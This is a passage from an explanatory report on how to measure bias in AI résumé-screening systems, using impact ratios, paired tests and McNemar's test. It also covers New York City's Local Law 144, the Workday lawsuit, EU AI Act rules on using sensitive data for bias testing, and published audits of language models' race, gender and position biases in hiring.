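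Other models are too lenient. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acted as human resources managers and assessed candidates from completed questionnaires. None rejected anyone, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate. If a real screening system passed every applicant, its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero, and a bias audit would find a selection rate of 100% in every group.

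## Measuring bias: selection rates and paired tests

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the running example are 500 men and 500 women, and the screening system advances 140 men and 100 women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the system advances, which is 28% for men and 20% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 20/28, or 0.71.

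Selection rates show how real applicants fared, but not whether the system reacted to their sex or to something else in their résumés. A provider can check this with a paired test, which submits the same application twice and changes only a signal of group membership, such as the name. A declaration needs both measures because a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Comparing groups in a real applicant pool

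An impact ratio of 0.71 fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under it, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. EU law has no equivalent threshold.

The rule is easy to use, but it doesn't account for the number of applicants. With 500 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.71 runs from 0.57 to 0.89, so even this pool is too small to show whether the system's long-run ratio is below 0.8. In a very large pool, a system can pass despite a difference that chance would almost never produce. For example, if it advances 30% of 10,000 men and 25% of 10,000 women, it passes with a ratio of 0.83.

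The ratio also depends on the overall share of applicants the system advances. A difference of 8 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.71 when the rates are 28% and 20%, but 0.91 when they are 90% and 82%. A provider should declare the selection rates and group sizes along with the ratio.

None of this takes qualifications into account. The same 140 men and 100 women could come from two quite different situations:

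| | Qualified men advanced | Qualified women advanced | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many qualified women as men | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 90% | 70% | 0.71 |
| More qualified men than women | 96 of 120 | 64 of 80 | 80% | 80% | 0.71 |

A qualified woman is three times as likely as a qualified man to be turned away in the first case, and equally likely in the second. Computer scientists call equal sensitivity across groups "equal opportunity", and equal sensitivity and specificity together "equalized odds". Even a system with equalized odds can fail the four-fifths rule. If sensitivity were 80% and specificity 90% for both sexes in the second case, the system would advance 134 men and 106 women, for an impact ratio of 0.79.

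Sensitivity by group is therefore more informative than the impact ratio, but it depends on the reference standard. If the recruiters who assessed the applicants underrated women, some of the 420 "unqualified" women in the second case could do the job, and the equal sensitivities would not show that the system turned many of them away. The impact ratio does not depend on a judgement about who is qualified, which is a good reason to report it as well.

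### When the name makes no difference but the résumé does

Suppose the system advances 30% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 10% of those with a career break, whatever their sex. Of the 500 men, 450 have an unbroken history, compared with 250 of the 500 women. The system then advances 140 men (135 + 5) and 100 women (75 + 25), as in the example above.

Changing "Anna" to "Thomas" in a paired test leaves the career break in the application, so no decision changes. The paired gap is zero, but the impact ratio is still 0.71. Whether the employer can justify that ratio depends on whether a career break predicts worse work in this job, and a paired test can't establish that.

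A system can also be biased when selection rates are equal. Suppose the women in another pool have stronger résumés than the men, and 32% of the women would advance under men's names. Under their own names, only 28% advance, the same rate as the men. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the women's names lower their selection rate by 4 percentage points.

US law makes a similar distinction. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, and disparate impact as a neutral practice's harsher effect on a protected group. EU law uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination. A paired gap is mainly relevant to direct discrimination and a low impact ratio to indirect discrimination, although group statistics can also help to prove intent.

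### Working out a paired test

In an invented test, a provider submits 10,000 résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| | Woman's version advanced | Woman's version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's version advanced | 2,050 | 350 | 2,400 |
| Man's version rejected | 250 | 7,350 | 7,600 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

The decision differs in 600 of the 10,000 pairs, a flip rate of 6%. Of these, 350 favour the man and 250 favour the woman, so the paired gap is (350 − 250)/10,000, or 1 percentage point in favour of men.

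If the name made no systematic difference, the 600 differing pairs would split like coin tosses, with about 300 on each side and a standard deviation of about 12. A count of 350 is four standard deviations above that. McNemar's test puts this into one number:

(|350 − 250| − 1)² / (350 + 250) = 99²/600 ≈ 16.3

Subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would give a result above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and one as high as 16.3 in about 1 in 20,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

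Pairing makes the test much more precise because it removes the effect of other differences between the résumés. If the provider had instead compared résumés from 10,000 men with résumés from 10,000 women and found the same rates of 24% and 23%, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The four-fifths rule is a poor standard for paired tests. A selection rate of 23% for women and 24% for men gives a ratio of 0.96, which easily passes, even though the qualifications in each pair are identical and leave no legitimate reason for the gap. Among 10,000 women with these résumés, that gap would mean 100 fewer advancing.

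The flip rate needs a baseline, because the same résumé can score differently from run to run, and some decisions would change even if the name didn't. The provider can measure this baseline by submitting identical copies of each résumé. If 5% of the identical pairs also get different decisions, the name accounts for little of the 6% flip rate. Random changes go in both directions about equally, so they don't create a gap, but they make a real one harder to detect.

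### How many pairs a test needs

The required number of pairs depends on the share of pairs with differing decisions, d, and the smallest gap the provider wants to detect, g:

n = (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − g²))² / g²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 stand for a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With d at 6%, as in the example, the results are:

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed |
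|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | about 1,200 |
| 1 percentage point | about 4,700 |
| 0.5 percentage points | about 19,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A test can easily find "no significant bias" just because it is small. If six of 200 pairs favour men and six favour women, the measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 percentage points in each direction. A provider that declares it found no gap should therefore also declare the largest gap the test could have missed.

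### Several pairs for the same job

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. But suppose the 10,000 pairs come from 100 job postings, with 100 résumés for each. If the model penalises women's names for warehouse jobs, it will probably do so in many of the warehouse pairs, so the hundredth pair for a posting adds less information than the first.

If m is the number of pairs per posting and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same posting, the variance of the measured gap grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 pairs per posting, even a small correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 10,000 pairs then carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. The confidence interval widens to between −0.2 and 2.2 points, which includes zero, so the gap that looked like a 1-in-20,000 event is no longer statistically significant.

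Clustered standard errors account for this. The provider can calculate the gap separately for each posting and base the uncertainty on how much the 100 gaps vary. Using more postings also narrows the interval. With ten pairs for each of 1,000 postings and the same correlation, it would run from 0.4 to 1.6. The same problem arises if the provider reuses one base résumé under several names or for several jobs.

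Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose an automated test suite for software that ranks candidates in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. The suite estimates uncertainty for one of its measures by resampling whole jobs. For the flip rate, it treats all pairs as independent, although the 500 pairs for each variant in the paper's example come from only five jobs. Five jobs are too few for a reliable estimate by either method.

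Their example also shows how a paired test can miss bias in rankings. For each job, the software ranks 100 neutral résumés and picks the top ten. It then ranks the same résumés again after the testers have added the same group signals, such as a woman's name and a disability, to all of them. Since the shortlist always has ten places, as many applicants enter it as drop out, so McNemar's test finds no difference even if the model heavily penalises the group. The suite's comparison of average scores could catch such a penalty, but its flip rate and its version of the impact ratio, which measures the share of the original shortlist that remains, could not. A better test would add the signals to one résumé at a time, leave the other 99 unchanged and record whether that applicant still makes the top ten.

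The suite includes applicants who clearly don't match the job as well as those who do, which is worth copying. A test on qualified applicants alone would miss a system that wrongly advances unqualified members of a favoured group.

### Intersecting groups

Reporting selection rates separately by sex and race can hide a disadvantage that affects only a particular combination of the two. Suppose a system advances 30% of white women and Black men but only 20% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large. The selection rate is then 25% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. The impact ratios for sex alone and race alone are all 1.0, but the ratio for Black women is 0.67 (20% divided by the highest group rate, 30%).

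Combining race or ethnicity with sex quickly makes the groups small. The US federal categories for workforce reports include seven for race and ethnicity and two for sex, which gives 14 combinations, or an average of 71 people per group in a pool of 1,000 applicants. If a lottery advanced 24% of the applicants, the highest group selection rate would typically be about 33% and the lowest about 15%. The lowest impact ratio would be around 0.5 even without bias, because the formula compares every group with the one that happened to have the highest rate.

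Paired tests don't depend on who applies, since the provider can write as many résumés as it needs, but each added group means more applications to score. Comparing 13 groups with a fourteenth, at 4,700 pairs per comparison, requires scoring about 66,000 applications. If the tests are independent, running 13 of them at the 5% level also gives a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm. Yashwant and colleagues run up to 90 comparisons and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. They also recommend fixing all thresholds before seeing any results, so that nobody can keep adjusting them until the system passes.

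### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires some of these numbers. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates are notified. The audit must cover the sex, race and ethnicity categories used in federal workforce reports, and must also give selection rates and impact ratios for combinations of those categories (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law*, 2023). The rule took effect on 5 July 2023 (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*).

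Auditors may leave a category out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. According to the payroll company ADP TotalSource (2026), they must then justify the exclusion and publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. In a pool of 1,000, such a category has fewer than 20 people, so one decision changes its selection rate by more than 5 points. Leaving it out avoids a misleading ratio, but it also means that the smallest groups get the least scrutiny.

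For tools that produce scores, the audit uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. An employer with many applicants will usually set its threshold much higher. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Then 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer advances only the top 10%, the rates are 11.7% and 8.3%, and the ratio falls to about 0.7. A provider should calculate the ratio at the threshold the deployer will use.

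Audits may also combine data from several employers, which can create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose one employer advances half of its 800 male and 200 female applicants, while another advances a tenth of its 200 male and 800 female applicants. Each has an impact ratio of 1.0. Together they advance 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.43. Combining data can also hide a real disparity, so a provider that uses data from several deployers should report results for each one separately where the samples are large enough.

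Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. It also does not require a paired test, sensitivity figures for each group, or any figures for age, disability or religion.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. A bias audit published under the law is therefore weak evidence that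 anyone has checked its numbers.

The categories may also need replacing. The city's rule takes them from workforce reports that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed abolishing in July 2026 (EEOC, 2026).

### Mobley v. Workday and US federal policy

The main US lawsuit over automated screening is against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections, some within hours. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the judge rejected the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Workday denies wrongdoing. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers,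 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments that the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the decisions at issue. The certification hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

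Whatever the legal merits of its argument, Workday is right that a single impact ratio for all customers would mix different features, thresholds and applicant pools. The same measurement problem undermines any single reassuring ratio that a vendor advertises for its product.

The federal government, meanwhile, has been abandoning disparate impact as a basis for discrimination claims. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directs the EEOC to stop pursuing such claims. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) predicts that the order will make it difficult for the agency to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, are unconstitutional as the agency interprets and applies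 them. The opinion rejects the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department said that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination.

Former EEOC leaders disagree. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that Supreme Court decisions over many years have treated the provisions as enforceable and constitutional. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The two sides also differ on the burden of proof. The Uniform Guidelines explain how an employer can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is related to the job, whereas the Justice Department would presume that it is. Under that presumption, an employer would need little evidence that its screening scores predict job performance.

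The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

The law has not changed. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* points out that the government's steps in June do not bind private employers. Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions, and applicants can still sue, as the Workday case shows. The four-fifths rule may soon lose its federal endorsement, but the impact ratio is simple arithmetic and will be just as useful without it.

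### Sensitive data for bias testing in the EU

EU law gives special protection to some personal data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, religion and health. Health data include most information about disability. A provider that wants figures for sex or age can process data on sex or age under the ordinary rules.

The European Union's 2026 amendment moved the permission to use protected data for bias testing into a new Article 4a of the AI Act, which requires the processing to be strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had called for strict necessity and robust safeguards in a joint opinion in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to the recitals, providers should be able to use the permission to prepare for the high-risk rules before those rules apply.

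A provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. For a paired test, the provider can invent applicants and give them names, memberships or disabilities, so it will rarely need anyone's real data. But invented applicants can't show how résumés differ between groups in a real pool, so the provider has a good argument for using real data to calculate impact ratios and sensitivity.

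The other conditions require the provider to pseudonymise the data, limit their reuse, control and document access, and record why the processing was necessary. The provider may not pass the data on or give other parties access to them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A provider that replaces its underlying model every few months may therefore need to collect new data for each retest.

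Article 4a permits the processing but doesn't oblige applicants to disclose anything. The most direct method is a voluntary questionnaire, kept apart from the application so that the answers reach neither the model nor the recruiter. If only 30% of applicants reply, their selection rates may differ from everyone else's, so the provider should declare the response rate. Guessing ethnicity from surnames avoids the questionnaire but introduces errors. It is probably still subject to the legal conditions, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that data indirectly revealing a sensitive characteristic can also be sensitive.

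Applicants usually deal with the employer, not the software vendor. Deployers may use the data under the same conditions, but the ban on passing the data on appears to rule out sending individual answers to the vendor. The deployer could instead calculate the counts for each group and share only those, provided the groups are large enough that the counts don't identify anyone. Article 4a does not require deployers to do this, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes, so a vendor that wants the figures should make them a contract requirement.

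Before the first deployer has used the product, there is no such pool. The vendor can recruit paid volunteers with real résumés and ask for their explicit consent, which is a separate legal basis under data protection law. Consent is more convincing from a volunteer than from an applicant, who may fear being rejected for refusing. But volunteers are not the people who will apply to a particular employer, so the vendor should label their impact ratio as a provisional estimate.

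## What bias audits of language models have found

Long before language models could read résumés, economists were sending employers matched résumés under different names. Their results give a rough baseline that a screening system has to improve on. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each randomly assigned a distinctively white or Black name. Résumés with white names got one callback for about every 10 sent, compared with one for about every 15 with Black names. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

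Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

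Both experiments took place in the United States, and a callback depends on more than the first reading of a résumé, so their results are only a rough benchmark for a screening system in Europe.

### Early audits of language models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, examined embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers. Software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description, without any model writing an answer. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons, but this figure doesn't measure how far a name moved an applicant down a ranking. A later paper, *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, reports that such models' rankings still change substantially when race or gender changes. If a product uses an embedding model to narrow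 the pool before a language model reads the résumés, an audit of the language model alone will miss that stage.

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues had language models write emails telling named applicants whether they had got a job. Men with white names received the most acceptances overall and men with Hispanic names the fewest, but the groups' ranking changed with the wording of the prompt.

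The prompts for these emails contained little more than the applicant's name. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues instead used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. They had a résumé and the transcript of a recorded interview for each of 801 applicants. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. The models summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire them.

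On average, women and non-white candidates received slightly higher ratings. Across the 11 models in the paper's *Supplemental Material*, this amounts to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates. The differences were largest at the highest thresholds.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 working paper, also reports impact ratios for the real applicants, whose qualifications differed. GPT-3.5 gave the top rating of 5 to a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of white applicants. A larger share of white applicants scored 4 or higher, and the shares scoring 3 or higher were nearly equal across the groups. The estimates are imprecise, but they all come from the same ratings, so the differences between them result only from the choice of threshold.

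### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design by Kline and colleagues to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name.

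The prompt told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and decide whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The model had to answer with a single word, "yes" or "no". The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time and, for the GPT-5 family, switched off the hidden reasoning before answering. The prompt named the employer, job title, location and date of the posting but included no job description, so the model had to infer what the job required.

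Gaps in the table are in percentage points. A positive gap means the model advanced white or male names more often, and a negative gap means it advanced Black or female names more often.

| Model | Share advanced in the race test | Race gap (95% confidence interval) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
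| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
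| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the panel from 2023, advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The resulting gap of 2.12 points is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. But the model advanced 91% of all candidates, so the Black candidates' impact ratio was about 0.98. That ratio does not show that their rejection rate was about a quarter higher than the white candidates'.

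None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by a margin that remains significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also favoured Black names, but their margins were significant only before the correction. The other four showed no significant gap. McNemar's test and a method that accounts for several pairs per posting lead to the same conclusions.

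For gender, Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women. The gap was largest for Claude 3 Haiku, at 5.80 percentage points. That model advanced only 25% of candidates, so it advanced about 22% of the men and 28% of the women. Although the applications were identical, the impact ratio was roughly 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule.

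Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then moved the models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, with race gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Other developers' models fit it less well. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, is the newest model in the panel and has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The comparison also has only one model on its "before" side.

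The paper also reports that models with a larger race gap tend to have a larger gender gap in the same direction. The correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both figures, but about zero if GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

A name can change many individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the man and the woman differently in 3,759 of 48,048 pairs, a flip rate of 7.8%. It advanced only the man in 1,873 of those pairs and only the woman in 1,886, so the differences almost cancel out in the average. Gao and colleagues didn't run identical pairs as a baseline, so some of these flips may be leftover randomness. The rest would be applicants who advanced or were rejected because of their names. A declaration that gave only the average gap would leave them out.

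The paper doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b, given the same prompt in both tests, advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test.

### Women preferred, but not for every question

By June 2026, evidence that language models prefer women extended beyond a single prompt. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models significantly favoured women, and the preference was strongest in professions where many women already work.

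Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, the women's share returned to half.

When the same models rated the CVs one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, the difference almost disappeared. Women scored higher by 0.09 standard deviations, and the difference was not significant for any single model. A product that scores each applicant separately and one that compares them in pairs could therefore get very different results from the same model.

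Gershzberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models acting as hiring managers three separate questions. The researchers used 120 real, anonymous résumés and varied the names or pronouns. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired, but five of the seven models offered women lower pay on average. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar, and the widest gap in any one field was 11 cents.

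The paper appeared in April 2026 but grew out of a 2024 thesis, and it tested older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Its bias score is based on 1 minus the p-value of a significance test, so the score rises with the number of queries even if the gap stays the same. A provider that used this score could appear more biased because it tested more thoroughly.

Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt consistently reduced the bias. Asking for reasons lowered applicants' chance of being hired by 15% to 40%.

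*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, tests whether the models respond to real differences in candidates' quality before it looks for bias. Most bias audits omit this check, which researchers call a positive control. Without it, a model that ignores the résumé altogether can appear unbiased, as Webster showed with the fast version of Grok.

The three models in the preprint passed the check. Race and gender still had very small effects when the audit used weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and talk of "culture fit" to provoke bias. This is better evidence of low bias than a single null result, although it covers only three models. One of them, an open-weight model that anyone can download, reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

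### Why the results differ

The audits contradict each other most clearly on GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured white and male names, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it slightly favoured women and minorities. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. Gaebler and colleagues name theirs, a version from January 2024, but Gao and colleagues say only that theirs dates from May 2023.

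The tasks also had little in common. One team showed the model a short profile for an entry-level job and accepted a one-word reply. Gaebler and colleagues gave it a full application from a teacher and had it write a summary before rating the candidate. When they repeated their test without the summary, without the interview and with four rewordings of the prompt, GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities. So neither the length of the application nor the summary explains the contradiction on its own. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same version of the model, which would show whether the model or the task caused the difference.

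So far, the reversal between 2023 and 2024 is better established for that prompt than for language models in general. There is stronger evidence that later models have no large preference for white names, because several teams found this with different materials.

Rozado's comparison of paired choices and single ratings better isolates the effect of the output format because the models and CVs stayed the same. A slight preference can decide a direct choice between two CVs, but it may not change a rating from 1 to 10, where ties are possible.

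The cause of the preference for women and minorities is less clear. Both Gao's and Gaebler's teams suspect post-training, the second stage of training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions and avoid offensive or harmful answers. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested this in *Monocultural Biases* by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose Black and female candidates. But two models accounted for nearly all of the change for race, and a third for about half of the change for gender. Post-training may explain the preference in some models, but these results don't support it as a general cause.

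A provider can find a published audit to support almost any claim about a model in its declaration. A vendor that builds on GPT-4o-mini could cite the model's race gap of 0.61 points and omit its gender gap of 1.85 points. Neither figure applies to the vendor's own prompt, threshold and job descriptions, but the vendor can use both to decide which biases to look for in its own tests.

### How a test can create or hide a gap

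*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, September 2026) showed how much results can depend on whether a model may declare a tie. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a final section on activities, interests and community work. Some hinted that the applicant was Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or from Australia's First Nations, and others gave no such hints.

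Nine open models compared résumés in pairs. When the prompt forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio against an Anglo candidate was 0.39, which would count as severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

For example, suppose a model compares 1,000 pairs of candidates and must name a winner each time. If it chooses the Anglo candidate in 720 pairs and the other candidate in 280, the ratio is 280/720, or 0.39. Now suppose the model is allowed to declare ties. It declares 940 and splits the other 60 pairs in the same proportion, 43 to 17. If the software settles ties by coin toss, the Anglo candidates win 513 pairs on average and the others 487, for a ratio of 0.95.

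Chen and Xiao found signs that the forced choices had little to do with ethnicity. The models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. They also preferred résumés with a final section to those without one, even when the section didn't signal a group. Résumés with a neutral section won 64.8% of their comparisons against a version without one, and those with group signals won between 58.8% and 63.4%.

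Rozado argues for the opposite approach, because direct comparison reveals biases that don't show up in separate ratings and the last few candidates for a real job often resemble each other. The right test depends on the product. A forced choice exaggerates the harm if the system may advance both candidates or refer a tie to a recruiter. But a system that has to fill a top ten must choose between real applicants, and some can lose a place because of a name or a missing hobby, even if a researcher would call that result an artefact of the test.

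Allowing ties doesn't make every model neutral either. When Castleman and colleagues let models abstain from choosing between equally qualified candidates, several still chose a candidate in many pairs.

The order of the candidates can even reverse a result. Rozado's models picked the first candidate in 63.5% of cases, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that position. Together with the overall 56.9% for women, this determines what happened in each order:

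| | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70% | 30% |
| Man listed first | 43% | 57% |

A tester who always put the man first would report that the models favoured men, while one who always put the woman first would overstate the preference for women, putting the woman's share 20 percentage points above half instead of 7. Running both orders and averaging the results removes this error from the bias estimate, but applicants are still affected if the product shows each pair only once. A list sorted by surname or time of application would then repeatedly favour the same people. The favoured position also varies. Roy and colleagues found that four newer models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second.

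A test can also hide a gap if the decision is too easy. Chen and Xiao had their models decide on each résumé separately as well. Most models advanced everyone, which is unsurprising because each résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most of the desirable ones. With no rejections, these models had an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group. Scores from 0 to 100 showed more detail, but any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points.

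A small difference in score can change the outcome only for applicants near the threshold, so a provider should include enough borderline résumés in a paired test for some decisions to change. But a test that uses only borderline résumés will overstate the gap in a pool where most applicants are clearly above or below the threshold. The declaration can give one figure for borderline applicants and another for a realistic mix.

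### What remains after the name is gone

Some employers remove names before screening, but this doesn't prove that a product can't discriminate, even though a vendor might offer it as proof. In Rozado's test, hiding the names produced equal results for men and women. But language models had written those CVs with instructions to leave out any sign of gender, so the name was the only one to remove.

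Real applications can reveal race and gender in many ways besides the name, such as through dialect or a job that mostly women do. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teachers' applications and found that GPT-3.5's impact ratios changed little. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict race and gender from the applications, and it did almost as well on the redacted versions as on the originals.

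Chen and Xiao tested how much of this information is in the languages an applicant lists, which software could delete as easily as a name. They gave every applicant the same language entry, English, and left hints about the applicant's group only in the final section of the résumé. On average, the models still named the intended group 76% of the time. They were always right when the hints were explicit, but with the faintest hints, their success rates ranged from 9% to 69%. An audit that used only explicit hints would therefore have found no difference among the nine models.

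A model can recognise a group without treating it differently, and in this experiment the scores hardly changed. Still, a provider can't conclude that a model treats applicants fairly just because their names have been removed. If the software deletes names before the model reads the application, a paired test that changes only the name will show no gap, because the model receives the same text both times. The provider has to vary details that remain in the application, such as membership of a community group or a women's sports team.

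### Age, disability and other groups

Most of these audits test race and gender, usually with American names and racial categories. A German employer can infer little from a gap between white and Black American names about how the same model treats Turkish or Polish applicants. The provider would need to test the model with names and cues that fit the countries where it sells the product.

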